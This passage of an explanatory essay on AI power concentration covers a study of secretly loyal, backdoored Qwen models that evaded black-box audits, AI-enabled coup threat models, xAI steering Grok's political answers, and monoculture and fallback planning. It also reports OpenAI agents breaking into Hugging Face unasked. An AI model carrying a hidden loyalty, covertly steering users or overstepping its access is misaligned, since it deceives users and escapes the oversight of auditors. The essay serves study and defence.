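When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published their paper, nobody had built a model with a hidden loyalty for research. Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe the first ones in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen model with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would help that politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

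The model acted on its loyalty in a particular situation, which a user could describe in many ways, rather than in response to a fixed phrase, as with a simple backdoor. It also adapted its answer to the conversation.

It appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted another politician. The models' other answers barely changed, so a customer comparing the models with the original on everyday tasks would have found little difference.

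Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty as an auditor with access only to a model's answers would. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its reply to see how it would continue, and tried each one 30 times on each model. When the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, none of the techniques revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When the auditor knew the politician but not the trigger, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers (17%), and many of the techniques still found nothing. An automated auditing program did no better without the politician's name.

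Giving the auditing program too much information caused false alarms. When it had both the politician's name and the trigger, the smallest original model, which had no hidden loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, compared with only 40% for the version with the loyalty. An auditor who pushes hard enough can get a suspicious answer from a model with no hidden loyalty, so any such result needs comparing with results from a model known to be clean.

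Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each conversation in a sample of 100 looked. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven worst-rated conversations were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. These counts are small, and the check missed many of the harmful examples, but finding even one could be enough to start an investigation.

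The experiment has other limits that matter for the coup argument. The loyalty took about 60,000 examples to train and still failed in nearly a third of suitable conversations, while a simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000. The loyalty was less reliable in conversations unlike those in training. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker with better data could close this gap, and could also disguise the data to get past the kind of check that worked here. They did not test methods that examine a model's internal calculations, though such methods have detected simpler backdoors in other research.

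The experiment shows that an outside audit can miss a hidden loyalty, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one reliable enough to control an army. Auditors need a company's permission to read its training data, and in this scenario the company's leader may have planted the loyalty.

### What would get in the way of an AI-enabled coup?

Rival companies and states are the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI have traded places at the top of the business market, Google and SpaceXAI sell competing models, and China has strong models with public weights. If several groups have systems of similar quality, none can overwhelm the others through exclusive access. This is a good answer to the argument about exclusive access for now, but it would become much weaker if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead.

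Rivals offer less protection against AI workforces loyal to one person. The danger depends on which systems run a country's army and ministries, and a government could buy them all from one supplier or require every supplier's model to obey the same person. A competitor with an excellent model but no soldiers under its control could do little about it. A foreign state could deter an invasion but would probably have trouble stopping a coup in another country.

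A single company's refusal may not stop a determined customer. When Anthropic would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours. Suppliers can block such uses only if enough of them insist on the same limits.

Courts can stop illegal orders, but they usually need time and officials willing to carry out their rulings. The South Korean court removed Yoon four months after lawmakers, soldiers and the public had stopped him. Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon produced rulings six to seven months after Hegseth announced his ban. Judges would therefore do little against a takeover that lasted a weekend, but they could do much more in the years before it by ruling on whether a government may replace police officers with machines or buy systems that obey one official. Those years may be the courts' best chance to act if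 replacing soldiers and officials is as slow as most government procurement.

Staff can also refuse or tell the public. The Pentagon's attempt to drop Claude took seven months partly because some staff deliberately delayed it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to remove this kind of friction. Inside an AI company, many people currently write training code, handle data and test models, so someone planting a loyalty in a model would have to deceive a lot of colleagues. Lamerton and Roger worked openly and had no colleagues to deceive, but the data check in their experiment suggests that an employee who looked at the right files might find the evidence.

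This protection shrinks as companies automate their own research, because fewer people would see each change. The employee who altered Grok in May 2025 got past review even at a company run by humans. A company could preserve this protection by requiring several people to approve any change to what a model favours, even when AI does the rest of the work.

An alternative is to build refusals into the systems, so that a military AI would reject an unlawful order as a soldier should. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about this, and the Pentagon has a legitimate concern. A company that decides what every machine will refuse holds a veto over the whole army, whereas thousands of soldiers would each make their own judgement. If the law set the limits and people outside the company could check them, nobody would have to trust the company or the general alone.

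Present systems are also too unreliable for a sensible plotter. When xAI tried to change Grok's politics, Grok praised Hitler. In one test, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked, while hundreds of others did not join in. A plotter who needed every robot to obey at the same moment would be taking an enormous risk. Unreliability makes a coup less likely to succeed, but an attempt could still do harm. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone staging such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could then more easily take power for itself.

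That reply assumes systems capable of doing so, which is another forecast. Together, the objections suggest that an AI-enabled coup in an established democracy is unlikely in the next few years. Most of them weaken if AI gets better at following orders and governments give it more jobs, so their strength today is weak evidence of how well they will hold in the 2030s.

### Steering what people are told

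Someone who controls a widely used AI system could gain a great deal by changing the answers that millions of people get about an election, a war or a company's products. They would not need to seize anything or have robots that obey them, and Grok's history shows that changing answers in this way is already possible.

According to WUSF (2025), Musk promised to "fix that by morning" after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, which is Musk's own view.

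The New York Times tested whether this was part of a pattern, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains the method. Through Grok's API, reporters asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked the same questions with the instructions xAI had used on different dates, so they could compare how each set affected the answers.

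According to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. An owner who wants a model to favor one political side can apparently largely succeed on some subjects but move it in the wrong direction on others. Better methods than a few sentences of instructions might work more evenly.

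One test question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May instructions, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics. With the early July instructions, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Several studies have found that right-wing violence is deadlier, but incidents and deaths are different measures. An answer can be defensible and still result from steering, so checking facts one at a time will not reveal the steering.

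xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and that version gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This is good evidence that the instructions, rather than the model's training, caused most of the slant.

A model may also favour its owner without being told to. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that Grok 4, released that July, often looked up Musk's opinions before answering, even on whether people should colonise Mars. xAI treated this as a fault. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the new instruction requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

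There is a case for letting an owner do this. Musk thinks rival chatbots have a left-wing bias. He said publicly that he would change Grok, and xAI published many of its instructions. Every provider shapes its model's answers, and newspapers have long had political leanings. But newspaper readers generally know their paper's leaning, while xAI described Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Most chatbot users also never see how the chatbot would have answered their question a week earlier.

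The Times measured only Grok's answers, not how much they changed people's minds. Even a tiny effect could matter at the scale of the largest assistants. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about some disputed issue, and steered answers changed the minds of one in 200 of them, that would be 600,000 people. These proportions are invented, and the real effect could be smaller or larger, but no newspaper owner reaches so many people with an answer written for each of them.

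### How could an outsider detect steering?

The simplest method is to ask the same questions regularly and look for changes. It is cheap for one question. If a share p of the answers normally take a particular side, the number of answers needed from each version to detect a shift of size d is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

This rule of thumb gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 answers before the change and 1,600 after it. Detecting a move of one percentage point takes about 40,000 each time, which a newspaper or a university can still afford.

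Choosing the questions is harder. A tester who asks only about elections and immigration won't notice if a model has begun to recommend its owner's satellites over a competitor's. The tester also has to use the same product as the public. Someone who tested only the business version of Grok would have found a fairly neutral model while people on X were getting slanted answers. The Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok because xAI had published their instructions, but that method would have missed the unpublished lines that xAI blamed for July's posts.

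A controller who wanted to avoid discovery could also steer only some users, such as those in one region or those whose questions suggest they haven't made up their minds. Tests from a researcher's account would then show no steering. To detect this, outsiders could test the system from accounts that resemble many kinds of user, or ask volunteers to share their conversations, though the volunteers would have to give up some privacy.

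A change in a system's answers doesn't prove that someone intended it. Providers update their models often, and the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users was an accident. Comparing several companies' models helps a little. If the news about a candidate changes, the answers from all the models should change, whereas a change in only one suggests a cause inside that company. Because models often make the same mistakes, agreement among them would not prove that the answers were fair.

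Finding a hidden loyalty takes much more work. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible beneficiary with each plausible trigger and comparing the results with matched controls. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible triggers and 20 test conversations for each combination, an auditor would have to run and grade 200,000 conversations, and would still be guessing which triggers to test.

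The most useful evidence that a provider is steering its users would be in the provider's training data and its records of who changed the system's instructions and when. A provider that is steering its users has every reason to withhold this evidence, so outsiders would have to rely on an employee willing to disclose it or an auditor with the legal power to demand it.

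## Would many AI systems be safer than a few?

Spreading work across more AI systems would limit how many people one outage, government order or hidden instruction could affect. But the extra systems may be less accurate and less secure than the few leading ones, and they add little safety if they fail in the same ways.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

Warnings about monoculture usually concern shocks, such as a disease that kills the only crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that relying on one algorithm can also do harm without a shock. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy a ranking from an algorithm company. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in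 random order, each choosing the highest-ranked person still available.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 6 and Cal 2. Most rankings put them in that order, but some mistakenly put Ana last, behind Ben and Cal. Each firm's staff make that mistake 20% of the time, and the algorithm makes it 5% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss Ana whenever it does, which is 5% of the time. If both use their own staff, they both miss her only when both teams overlook her, which happens 20% × 20%, or 4%, of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

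| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.80 | 8.26 |
| Firm uses its own staff | 7.66 | 7.84 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it, and each ends up with 7.80 when it could have had 7.84. The combined total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its staff, because then they miss Ana only 1% of the time. But the firm using its staff would get the lowest figure in the table, so neither firm has a reason to make that choice.

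Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Then there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the staff but leaves both firms worse off. But an algorithm that is accurate enough still helps everyone. In the example, one that overlooked Ana only 3% of the time would do better than two separate teams, even if both firms used it.

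The loss is usually small. It is 0.5% in the example, and Kleinberg and Raghavan found about 4% in one case with three candidates. With three firms and four candidates, each firm averaged 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing made no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm did better using the same ranking as its rival than using its own equally accurate one. A small loss is also hard to notice because it causes no sudden failure.

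Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) found a limit for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. When no firm would gain by changing only its own choice, the firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement.

The proof starts with the people the firms would have hired in the best arrangement. If other firms have already hired enough of them to account for at least half of their total value, the firms together have at least half the best total. Otherwise, firms could get more than half of it by switching to the rankings they would have used in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be getting at least that much.

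The result holds only if every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss has no limit. The three researchers call their result reassuring, but a guarantee of half is weak, and it covers only the quality of decisions while everything is working.

### Which objections to monoculture survive?

Raghavan now thinks critics overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to three objections to monoculture, using hiring as their main example.

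The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If three people compete for two jobs, one will miss out whether or not the firms share a ranking. Someone rejected by one firm can also still be hired by another, because the first firm's runner-up may be the second firm's top choice. Separate algorithms can shut people out too, since someone whom 90 firms all rank second could end up with nothing if each firm has a different favourite. Discrimination may also be easier to find when there is only one ranking to check.

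The best data on this come from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score job applicants on online games they play. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than expected by chance. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

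The 4% can't just be hopeless candidates, because every applicant would have been recommended for at least one position if they had applied for them all. But the study measured recommendations rather than hiring, so someone whom pymetrics rejected ten times may have found work with an employer that didn't use it. The study shows that shared screening concentrates rejections on the same people, which is compatible with Hedden and Raghavan's point that the total number of jobs stays the same.

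Their reply works only where places are limited, as with jobs, college admissions and, roughly, loans. If every clinic's AI misses the same rare disease, no other patient benefits. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future research. Most uses of ChatGPT or Claude, such as tax advice or programming, also have no fixed number of places, so the reply does little to defend monoculture there.

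The second objection is that people have less control over their own results when firms share a score. A rejected applicant might learn from the experience and do better at the next firm, but not if that firm receives the same score. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so the objection applies only to a caricature. But pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so at least one real product fits the caricature fairly well.

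People also worry that if every firm uses the same algorithm, a trick that fools it will work at all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with many algorithms, an applicant could still choose one firm and cheat its test. That is true, but the trick would work only at that firm. Their better suggestion is to score applicants on the average of many algorithms, so that fooling one of them gains little.

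The third objection is that many separate judgments contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan agree that this objection has force, especially when people have to discover which options are good. Suppose a good restaurant gets a few bad reviews in its first week. If everyone uses the same recommendation system, that system may stop suggesting the restaurant, and nobody will find out that the reviews were unlucky. With several systems that don't share data, at least one will probably have seen better early reviews. Hedden and Raghavan proved for a simple version of this problem that, given enough time, a shared system is more likely than separate systems to miss the better of two options.

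In practice, large platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and a small number of users who ignore the recommendations can provide enough new information for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan also propose combining many algorithms into an ensemble. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble led to the best hires, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind. They doubt that ensembles are always practical, because someone would have to gather all the information held in the separate algorithms. Combining the judgments of hiring managers, for example, would mean asking every one of them.

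An ensemble would also leave everyone dependent on a single service. If that service went down or an intruder altered it, every firm would be affected at once, no matter how many algorithms the ensemble combined. Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture concerns the quality and fairness of decisions and does not address outages or attacks.

### The security case for a few large providers

Much of the cost of protecting an AI service is the same whatever its size. A provider needs people who watch for intruders at night, strict controls on who can copy the model weights, and experts who try to break its safeguards. If that costs $20 million a year, a provider with 10 million paying customers spends $2 per customer, while one with 10,000 would have to spend $2,000. The smaller provider will probably buy less protection.

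These figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. Size does not guarantee good security, as the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale suggest. A bigger provider is also a more valuable target, so it needs better protection to be equally safe.

There is better evidence that relying on a single provider makes repair faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer of a model with public weights cannot make users install a fix, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix it for all its customers at once. But a provider can introduce a fault just as quickly, as OpenAI did with an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The advantage of a single provider therefore depends on how carefully it tests changes and whether it introduces them gradually.

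Public weights also make misuse harder to prevent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that attackers can target these models in more ways than closed ones, and that no existing technique reliably prevents tampering. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), users have already retrained numerous open models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards. Sites such as Hugging Face can at least deter many casual users by deleting dangerous models.

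### Do open models make dependants safer?

Supporters of open models answer that customers of closed models have given up control of something they need. With public weights, security teams can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, even without an internet connection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that this helps them respond to attacks faster and depend less on a few closed providers. The investigation at Hugging Face, which relied on open models, supports part of this claim.

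*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that open models spread power and reduce single points of failure, but warns that no single developer can control them and that they allow misuse nobody can monitor. Both the benefits and the risks arise because nobody can take an open model away, so hospitals and criminals alike can rely on it.

Open models also protect deployers if a provider shuts down or cuts off their access. But many deployers run these models on rented machines, so they would need a second host ready before the first one failed.

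Public weights do not protect against shared errors, because ten hospitals that each run a copy of the same open model will make the same mistakes on the same scans. Protection against both stoppages and shared errors requires different models running on different machines.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in tiers, based on each model's demonstrated safety and how it might be misused. The best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an open model from one of the safer tiers would probably be an adequate fallback for most office work.

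The compromise gets harder as open models improve. If open models lag in hacking by as much as they do in general ability, one as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos 5 could appear by mid-2027. Keeping that model private would be reasonable, but it would leave deployers with fallbacks that are further behind the best models.

### One provider against ten

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large provider serves 100 users and has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If ten less careful providers served ten users each, and each had a 2% chance of failing, failures would affect an average of two users a year instead of one. But if the providers failed independently, all 100 users would be far less likely to be affected at once.

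The large provider is better on average. Its failures would affect an average of one user a year (1% × 100), while the small providers' failures would affect two (10 × 2% × 10). Failures would also be more frequent among the small providers, with at least one of the ten failing in about 18% of years, compared with 1% for the large provider.

The small providers are much less likely to fail most of the users at once. With one provider, half or more of the users lose their service with probability 1%. With ten independent providers, at least five would have to fail in the same year, and the probability of that is

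Σ C(10, j) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.00007%

which is less than one in a million. C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which j providers fail. Even this overstates the danger, because independent failures in the same year could be months apart.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's failures come from one cause that hits all ten, such as a fault at a shared data centre (a beta factor of β = 0.1). The probability of a mass failure then rises from practically zero to 0.1 × 2%, or 0.2% a year, which is one year in 500. That is still only a fifth of the probability with the large provider.

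More generally, if the single provider fails with probability p₁ and each small one with probability p₂, ten small providers make a mass failure less likely only if

β × p₂ < p₁

Here that means β has to be below 0.5. If the small providers each failed 5% of the time, it would have to be below 0.2. Less reliable providers therefore need to be more different from one another to be worth having. The overlap between the Claude and ChatGPT failures would satisfy either limit, though one morning's outage is too little evidence to rely on. The low overlap in outages also doesn't extend to wrong answers, which models from rival companies often share.

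Whether a rarer mass failure is worth an extra user lost each year depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Economists have studied a similar problem with banks. If every bank spreads its money over the same investments, each one is safer, but they all fail together. *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013), which builds on research by Beale and colleagues, assumes that when n banks fail together the harm is nˢ. If s is 1, harm is proportional to the number of failures. If s is 2, ten simultaneous failures do 100 times as much harm as one. The same rule gives the following results for the users in the example.

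| Arrangement | Users failed per year, on average | Chance that half or more fail | Average harm if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| Ten independent providers | 2 | 0.00007% | 24 |
| Ten providers, a tenth of failures shared | 2 | 0.2% | 41 |
| Ten providers, half of failures shared | 2 | 1% | 111 |

When s is 1, the large provider is always better. If the ten small providers fail independently, they become the better choice at an s of about 1.3, where failing all 100 users together does roughly four times as much harm as failing them one at a time. If half of their failures are shared, they are worse than the large provider at every value of s in this range.

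When users depend on the same backup, harm tends to grow faster than the number of users who lose the tool. If one hospital in a city loses its AI triage tool, ambulances can go to the others. If five lose theirs, the remaining hospitals may be full. For a tool that drafts birthday messages, harm probably grows in proportion to the number of users. For tax software, it might grow more slowly, because a tax office would be more likely to extend its deadline for everyone than for a few people. A city should therefore pay for variety in its triage tools before variety in its writing assistants.

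The example also assumes that a failure hurts only the provider's own users, but someone who steals a model that can help with cyberattacks can attack anyone. The relevant risk for such a model is the chance that at least one provider loses its copy, which is about 18% a year with the ten providers and 1% with the one. Fewer copies are therefore safer for models that dangerous. Having more providers helps most with the ordinary models that many services need every day.

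### Can one dataset produce models that fail differently?

Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has looked for ways to reduce the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all get the same case wrong. It covers models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Whether this is possible depends on why the models fail.

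Sometimes the cause is missing data. Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a group that would repay its loans, but the training data has nobody from that group. Every model trained on it may reject them, however many models the developer trains. With 100 randomly chosen people in the data, the chance of missing the group completely is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 500 people it falls to about 0.7%, and reaching one in a million takes nearly 1,400. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. Ten banks using ten models would therefore not protect this group if all the models were trained on the same incomplete records.

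In other cases, a model makes an error because of chance in its training. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees examples, and a computer generates these choices from a starting number called a seed. Training the model again with a different seed may fix the error.

This works provably well for a method that is replicable, meaning that with the same seed it nearly always gives the same answer on a case even when the training data changes. Its mistakes then come mostly from the seed, so each new seed is a fresh chance to be right. If q is the chance that one model gets a case wrong, ρ is the chance that a change of data changes the answer, and k is the number of models, then the chance that all of them are wrong is at most

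(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for most datasets. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the bound for five models is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the datasets the developer might have drawn.

However, replicable training needs a lot of data. Unless a developer wants replicability for some other reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data into separate parts and training a model on each. If each model has a 20% chance of getting a case wrong, three models trained on separate data will all be wrong 0.8% of the time. Each part must be large enough to train a good model. In the simplest setting, where a perfect rule exists, two models each trained on half the data can be less likely to fail together than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

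Many companies now start from the same pretrained base model and adapt it, which undoes part of this benefit. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 20% error rate on some kind of case and the other half lead to no errors, so the average error rate is 10%. Two products built on separate base models would both be wrong on 1% of these cases, on average. If they share a base model, this rises to 2%, because both inherit any weakness it has. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in separately written programs.

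Cohen and colleagues have not extended the theory to models that write text, so it doesn't show how to make chatbots fail differently. It applies more directly to a company that sells screening tools to many banks or employers and could train each customer's model on different data. Each model would probably be slightly less accurate than one trained on all the company's data. A bank comparing products would choose the more accurate one, as the two firms did with Ana, unless a regulator or the banks together asked for models that differ.

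## What can an organisation that depends on these systems do?

A single bank can decide what happens to its own work when a model fails, even though it can't make the AI market more varied. The first step is to list every task that uses a model, because the bank can't prepare a fallback for a model it doesn't know it uses. For each task, it then rates the harm if the model stops or goes wrong, sets the longest acceptable interruption, chooses a fallback and rehearses the switch.

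### Finding every use of a model

An organisation can find most of the models its staff use directly by checking its payments to AI companies and its network traffic records. For models inside software it buys, it has to ask each supplier which model the software uses and who hosts it, and require in the contract that the supplier report changes. TechInformed's *IBM study puts a profit number on AI vendor dependency* notes that NIST, the American standards agency, has warned about untraceable outside components in AI systems.

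The software supplier belongs on the list of dependencies, along with the model. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot for students and parents. By July the company that built it, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was offline, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*

Few organisations seem to have a good list of the AI systems they depend on. *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, describes a survey of 1,000 executives in early 2026, in which only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies. IBM sells software for managing AI systems, so it benefits if executives worry about these dependencies.

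### Rating the harm and setting a time limit

An organisation can rate each task twice, once for how much a stoppage would matter and once for how much wrong or hostile output would. Some hospitals, for example, use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Losing such a tool would matter little, and a clinician would usually see a bad draft before it reached a patient.

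The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends sorting AI systems into three tiers by their importance to the business, and puts transcription and translation in the lowest. That ranking makes sense for stoppages but not for errors. A hospital could wait a day for a transcript, but a transcript that changed a dose from 15 milligrams to 50 could harm a patient. Organisations should therefore rate each task separately for stoppages and for errors, using the first rating to decide how quickly a fallback must take over and the second to decide how much checking the task gets.

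The time limit has to cover everything between the failure and acceptable work resuming:

time to notice + time to decide + time to switch + time to check ≤ longest tolerable interruption

Suppose a call centre can manage for an hour without its AI. If staff need 10 minutes to notice the failure, 15 to get a manager's approval, 5 to switch and 20 to check the new answers, they finish with 10 minutes to spare. If the manager is asleep, staff miss the one-hour limit, however quick the software is. Checking takes time because a model can give different answers to the same input. For this reason, Johnny Yu, an analyst quoted in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, recommends examining outputs after any recovery.

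### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Cost | Quality | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Very low | Usually close to the main model | A bad update, or withdrawal of the newest model | Loss of the provider, and errors both models share |
| Rival provider's model | A second contract and a second set of tests | Similar overall, different in detail | An outage or cutoff at one provider | Shared hosting and shared errors |
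| Model on one's own machines | Hardware and staff | Often somewhat lower | Outages and cutoffs at every provider | Shared errors, and faults in one's own machines |
| Fixed program | Low once someone has written it | Predictable, but poor on unusual cases | Any failure of a model | Cases the rules don't fit |
| Trained person | High | Good on hard cases, but slow | Any failure of a model | Large volumes, and skills that have faded |

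An older model protects against new faults, but not against those that both versions inherited. Kim and colleagues found that two related Meta models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Running the same model through another host, such as a cloud company that also sells it, doesn't protect against faults in the model either. But it is probably the cheapest protection against trouble on the provider's servers, and Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) suggests it for organisations that don't want the work of supporting two different models.

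That work is considerable. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, says an organisation that deploys two models needs a permanent set of tests for both, because their results will differ. In IBM's survey, 28% of executives mainly used four or more AI vendors, but reducing risk ranked last among the reasons for having several. Most had acquired them because departments and regions chose vendors separately.

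A rival system also has to take over work in progress. Yu doubts that the state of a conversation can simply move to another model. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests a partial solution, in which software forwards the earlier messages from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, which must then answer a question that depends on them. The developers also tried Google's Gemini as another fallback, on a free account that allowed 15 requests a minute. With 100 conversations running at once, the limit led to a large number of repeated requests, and they left Gemini out of the final results. Even without repeats, giving each conversation one reply would have taken nearly seven minutes. A business would normally pay for a higher limit, but that limit has to cover its full workload, not just the few requests it sends to keep the account open.

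An organisation that runs a model on its own machines avoids the provider's limits but has to make the model work itself. In one pilot, described below with the bank example, an open model called GLM-5.3 returned usable replies to only 59% of 150 cases because its hidden reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer. An organisation would need to find a problem like this before an outage.

A fixed program can be very simple. Thoughtworks suggests returning to ordinary keyword search when AI search fails. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a simulated traffic-light controller that switches to simpler settings whenever its language model fails. Its average performance over time is

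(1 − p) × full performance + p × fallback performance

where p is the share of periods in which the model fails. The controller kept working, though less well as p rose. For planning, this average can mislead. If full performance scores 100, the fallback scores 70 and the model fails 5% of the time, the average is 98.5, but drivers in the outage get 70. The simulation also made each failure independent, whereas a real outage could hit every junction in a city during the same rush hour.

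No fallback in the table covers every failure, so an important task may need two. For example, a rival provider could take over in an outage, while a fixed program or a person checks for errors that both providers' models might make.

### How to check that two providers are separate

A deployer can start by asking its main and fallback providers in writing which cloud company and region handle its requests, then check their public incident records for periods when both had trouble. Providers may refuse to answer or may later move the work, so it is more reliable for engineers to block all connections to the main provider and its cloud host for an hour and see whether the fallback still answers. This test catches dependencies on the deployer's side, but it can't reveal a data centre that the fallback provider uses behind its own service.

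The same test should cover any gateway that connects to both providers, such as LiteLLM. A direct connection to the fallback, with its own keys, keeps the fallback available if the gateway fails or an attacker gets into it.

Organisations can easily forget that staff may sign in to both AI services through the same login system. If that system fails, staff lose access to both services even though the models still work. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* reports that Amazon's October 2025 outage also affected authentication. A few emergency accounts that bypass the usual login would help, as long as the organisation guards them closely.

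An organisation can find out how often two models make the same mistakes by testing both on its own past cases with known answers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the main model gets 40 wrong and the rival gets 50 wrong, including 25 of the same cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about two cases. The more useful figure is that the rival gets only 15 right out of the 40 cases the main model gets wrong, so it could correct fewer than half of those mistakes.

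*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful way to test whether two models make the same mistakes. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question, and the measure is how often both give the same wrong answer. Repetition matters because a model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. The test set should also contain many difficult cases, since a model with a 1% error rate makes only about ten mistakes in 1,000 questions, too few for a good comparison.

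Which rival an organisation chooses makes some difference. In Spiro's forecasting test of three models, GPT-4o and Claude had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.82. Gemini's errors had a correlation of about 0.74 to 0.75 with those of each of the other two. Newer models may differ.

Voting among many models is a poor substitute for this test. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because weaker models' votes counted equally, and a vote of the best three might have done better.

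Disagreement among the models was much more informative. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so if a lawyer had reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6% of the answers could have been wrong and unreviewed. The lawyer might have had many questions to review, though.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent should have its own account, with access only to what its task needs. A refund agent might be able to read orders and issue refunds of up to $200, at most 60 an hour. A separate program has to enforce those limits, because a limit written into the agent's instructions is only a request that the model may not follow. The limits also put a ceiling on the damage:

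largest loss = largest action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it

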